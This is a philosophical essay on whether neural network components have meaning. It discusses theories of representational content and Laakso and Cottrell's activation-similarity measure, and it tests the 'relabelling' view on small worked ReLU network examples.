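Block accepts that it would be chauvinistic to demand that other minds work like ours. Suppose that Martians behave just as we do, but psychologists find that the two species' minds differ as if their designers had made different engineering choices. One species might reason directly with sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a more logical notation. Block would not deny that the Martians are intelligent, because he claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, are not enough for intelligence.

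The machine could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>400</sup> strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This does not weaken Block's argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, since a definition must also cover merely possible cases. But it limits what the argument implies about real networks, which are far too small to store such a table. If a network of limited size behaves well enough on enough different inputs, its behaviour is evidence that it does more than look up answers. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that memorisation and a probabilistic form of table look-up cannot explain some of the behaviour of language models, and that internal representations must be partly responsible.

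Block's argument is about the intelligence of a whole system, but a small example extends it to components. Two networks each add a pair of digits. Each digit has ten inputs, one for each possible value, and the input for the digit's actual value is 1 while the rest are 0. The first network has a hidden neuron for each of the 100 pairs. Its neuron for 3 and 5 computes max(0, x<sub>3</sub> + y<sub>5</sub> − 1), which is positive only for that pair, and has an outgoing weight of 8. The second network has one hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of 1. The neuron's incoming weight from each input equals the value that input represents, so its activation is the sum of the two digits.

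Both networks give the right answer for all 100 pairs. It is natural to describe the hidden neuron in the second network as representing the sum, and to say that no hidden neuron in the first does. Anyone who means this as a claim about meaning has rejected claim (c). A defender of claim (c) could reply that the networks differ only in their wiring. Choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of what gives a component its content.

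### What could make a neuron mean "dog"?

Suppose a hidden neuron in an image classifier responds to photographs of dogs, and occasionally to a badly lit horse. The simplest theory is that it represents whatever activates it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why Jerry Fodor rejected this kind of theory. On this theory, the neuron's content is "dog or badly lit horse", so it can never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The dog also activates the neuron through a chain of causes, including a pattern of light and a pattern of pixels, and correlation alone does not show whether the neuron represents the dog or something later in the chain.

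Some theories also make a neuron's content depend on its internal causal role, meaning everything that activates the neuron and everything it affects in turn. The dog neuron might receive signals from neurons for fur and snouts, and send signals to one for mammals. Another network could give the same labels for the same inputs without any of these steps, so the two networks could differ in content.

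Other theories emphasise how later parts of the system use the neuron. In Yetman's version, four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation. The neuron must carry information about dogs, the network must be able to exploit this information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to dogs, and the neuron must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. Suppose half the photographs show dogs, and the neuron responds to all of these and to a tenth of the others. Knowing whether the neuron is active then provides 0.76 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, about whether a photograph shows a dog. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero could carry the same amount of information, but it would fail the fourth condition because it has no effect on the network's behaviour.

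Claim (c) about idle neurons therefore holds under a theory based on use. Changing such a neuron's incoming weights so that it responds to bicycles would not change what the network represents. But the theory still distinguishes the two adding networks, because only one uses an intermediate sum.

According to teleosemantic theories, a state in an animal represents what evolution selected it to indicate, and training could play a similar role in networks. Suppose one team labels the dogs in a set of photographs and another labels the canines, a family that includes wolves. If the only canines in the photographs are dogs, both teams have the same training data and could end up with identical weights. If a neuron that detects the labelled animals later responds to a wolf, it makes a mistake in the first team's network but not in the second's. On this view, a component's meaning depends on its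 history, so even the complete set of weights doesn't determine it.

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard challenge to theories that require the right history for content. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a person, whose thoughts would have no content on these theories. A similar case for networks would be random initial weights that happened to match those of a trained network. As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from success and failure. The implications for a network whose weights never change are less clear. Perhaps such a network could acquire content if people kept using it because it worked.

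A fourth approach relies on structural resemblance, which Townsend (2023) describes as a systematic match between the relations among representations and the organisation of what they represent. A city map is one example. In the classifier, the activations for dogs might be closer to those for wolves than to those for bicycles. On this approach, a single neuron has content only as part of a larger pattern.

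| What determines content | Can functionally equivalent networks differ? | Can networks with identical weights differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal causal role | Yes, if they reach the output by different steps | No |
| Use by later parts | Yes, if they use different intermediate results | No |
| Training history | Yes | Yes |
| Structural resemblance | Yes, if their activations form different patterns | No |

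All four theories therefore contradict claim (c), but they disagree about which networks differ in content. The last column assumes that the networks' surroundings don't matter. Shea's own theory combines use with a history of learning or design, so the categories can overlap.

### Can different networks share a content?

If a component's content depends on the rest of its network, two networks built differently might never have components with the same content. Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised this problem in 1992 against Paul Churchland, who had proposed that a concept is a position in a space. For example, a face could be a point whose coordinates include the width of its nose, and similar faces would be close together. Fodor and Lepore replied that positions in two people's spaces can be compared only if the spaces have the same axes, and that deciding whether two axes mean the same thing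 raises the original problem again.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (1998) proposed comparing two networks by the distances between their activations instead of by their axes. One shows both networks the same inputs, calculates the distance between the hidden activations for each pair of inputs within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, and the method doesn't require knowing what any single neuron means. Laakso and Cottrell developed it further in a 2000 paper.

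Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of several encodings, which they compared to the senses of different species. Five networks with the same encoding and different initial weights had correlations above 0.87. Across three of the encodings, the correlations were above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with the same encoding and three to ten hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another.

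The method did less well with a fourth encoding, which numbered the samples in order. In the second experiment, networks with this encoding had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that received the measured colours, although both kinds learned the same five categories. Laakso and Cottrell suspected that they had trained these networks for too short a time, but the result does not support their conclusion that the measure works regardless of how the inputs are encoded. The high correlations are also partly a product of the task, because any network that groups the samples into five categories will tend to put samples of the same colour close together.

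In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the wrong question. Laakso and Cottrell measured a space whose axes are neurons, but the axes of Churchland's space are properties such as the width of a nose. Similar patterns of neural activity might have similar contents, but somebody has to argue for this. Suppose a pattern in a small brain makes an animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain with different connections, the same pattern might do something else or nothing.

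In one of their examples, two people agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on the three shared axes but are hardly the same. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that one space can be part of a larger one. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses every axis. For the person who thinks rocks are animate, rocks would be further from bricks and closer to animals, so the correlation between the two people's spaces would fall.

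Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity can replace identity. Being in a coma is similar to being dead, but a sentence true of a dead man may be false of a comatose one. Two landscapes can look very much alike even though only one has a tiger in it. With 627 samples, Laakso and Cottrell's score summarises 196,251 pairwise distances, so it could be high even if the networks differed on the few distances that mattered most.

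Their third argument is against Churchland's theory rather than the measurement. If a concept's content comes from its position relative to the axes, the axes must get their content from elsewhere. Churchland said they get it from causal links to the world. But Fodor and Lepore ask why, if a link to red things is enough to give an axis its content, a link to dogs isn't enough to give the concept of a dog its content.

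Rescaling creates another difficulty for anyone who equates content with distances. Suppose that two ReLU neurons have the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on three inputs. Rescaling the second neuron by a factor of 10 changes the last pair to (0, 10) but does not affect the output. The three distances change from 1, 1 and 1.41 to 1, 10 and 10.05, and the correlation between the two lists is only 0.50. These functionally equivalent networks would therefore seem less alike than Laakso and Cottrell's networks with different numbers of neurons. (Sigmoid neurons, which cannot be rescaled in this way, don't have this problem.)

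Similar distances can also mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that comparing brains with deep networks by these distances, a method called representational similarity analysis, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. Landau and Keren make a related point about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that evidence that two models arrange their inputs alike does not show what either model represents, or what would count as a mistake.

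### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine argued that even a complete record of behaviour would not settle what words refer to. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", since all three are present whenever one is. The linguist cannot settle the question by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the word for "same" also needs translating, and the linguist can adjust its translation to fit any of the three meanings.

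In later work Quine generalised the argument. Suppose we reinterpret the name "Rover" as referring to everything in the universe except Rover, and "is a dog" as true of anything that consists of everything except one dog. "Rover is a dog" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. The two changes cancel, much as the changes to a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights do.

Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which interpretation is correct. He would therefore have agreed with claim (c) that nothing hidden settles the matter, but not that behaviour gives words a definite reference. Flyxion avoids the problem by equating meaning with the function that a network computes. An image classifier then has a perfectly definite meaning, which is its rule for turning pixels into labels, but that rule does not determine whether the label "dog" refers to dogs or to undetached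 dog parts.

Looking inside the network does not resolve Quine's problem either. A neuron that is active when there is a dog is also active when there are undetached dog parts, and later layers use it in the same way on both interpretations. The training photographs of dogs also showed dog parts, so they do not favour either interpretation. Researchers who reject claim (c) because they want to distinguish "dog" from "wolf" may have good reasons, but this ambiguity would remain.

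### Where relabelling ends

A middle view is that a component keeps its meaning when neurons are only relabelled, for example by reordering or rescaling them, but may lose it under other changes that preserve the network's input-output behaviour. This resembles Block's position on intelligence, which allows many internal designs but excludes some. The middle view needs a test for when a change is only relabelling.

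A possible test using interchange interventions is to pair up the components of two functionally equivalent networks, make the same swaps of activations between inputs in both, and check whether the outputs always agree. Rescaled networks pass this test. The hidden symmetries of the earlier network max(0, h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub> − 1) are less obvious cases. The table compares this network with two functionally equivalent ones. In the last column, the second neuron's activation comes from the input (5, −1) instead.

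| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Output on (5, 1) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, x<sub>1</sub>) | max(0, x<sub>2</sub>) | 2 | 4 |
| Shifted | max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + 1000) | max(0, x<sub>2</sub>) | 2 | 4 |
| Tilted | max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − 2x<sub>2</sub>) | max(0, −x<sub>2</sub>) | 2 | 0 |

The tilted network fails the test. It also fails if we pair its neurons with the original's the other way round, because the corresponding swap then gives 6. By this standard the tilted network has a different mechanism, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

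The shifted network passes every such test. Its first neuron is active at x<sub>1</sub> = −500, where the original is not, but the later neuron has a bias of −1001 and never responds to this extra activity. Whether the two networks' first neurons have the same meaning depends on the theory of content. A researcher who looked only at which inputs activate them would describe them differently. If content depends on use, they have the same content, because the later neuron makes the same use of both.

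The result of the test also depends on the size of the components. If the component is the entire hidden layer, swapping its activations produces the output for the other input, so all functionally equivalent networks pass. At that level the middle view becomes the invariance thesis. Smaller components make the test more demanding. In an attention head, mixing the 64 coordinates of the query preserves the role of the query as a whole but not of each coordinate. Similarly, the modulo-4 machine has the same four states in every coding, but only some codings have a bit for parity. A group of neurons can therefore have the same meaning in two networks even if its individual neurons have different meanings. The test would also be useless if it allowed arbitrary re-encodings, because almost any algorithm for a task could then be matched to almost any network that performs it.

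Two networks can pass the test without working alike throughout. One could compute the sum of two digits directly, and another could look it up with 100 neurons and pass it to a single neuron. Swapping the activation of the neuron that holds the sum has the same effect in both networks, so the two neurons could have the same meaning even though different computations precede them. Someone who thinks that a neuron's meaning depends on its whole causal role would disagree.

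In the position paper *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, Vacslav Glukhov (2026) argues more generally that neither behaviour nor internal structure settles whether two trained systems are the same. Finitely many tests can show that two systems behave differently but cannot prove that they behave alike, and many different weight settings compute the same function. He therefore asks researchers to state which differences they ignore, for example with a "gauge fix", a rule that chooses one representative from each set of equivalent weight settings. A compressed copy of a model might count as the same system if its behaviour is close enough to the original's, but as a different one if the weights are compared. The question matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires information that makes certain AI systems identifiable and traceable.

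Glukhov's two arguments show somewhat less than he suggests. The limits of testing restrict what people can find out, but two systems could compute the same function even if nobody could prove it. Many weight settings can be equivalent, but a file of weights still identifies one particular network. The equivalence only makes weights too strict a standard of sameness for some purposes. His arguments support the more modest claim that "the same model" has several reasonable meanings.

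Williams and colleagues similarly question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, find more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings, and a broad feature at one setting can split into several narrower ones at another. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the right features. Williams and colleagues suggest that different decompositions may be useful for different purposes, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling one of them the correct level.

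Even when we choose a level of description for practical reasons, some answers are still matters of fact. An engineer who wants to compress a network may treat the whole hidden layer as one component and ignore the difference between the original network and the tilted one. That difference matters if the engineer plans to edit the second neuron, because the same swap gives 4 in one network and 0 in the other.
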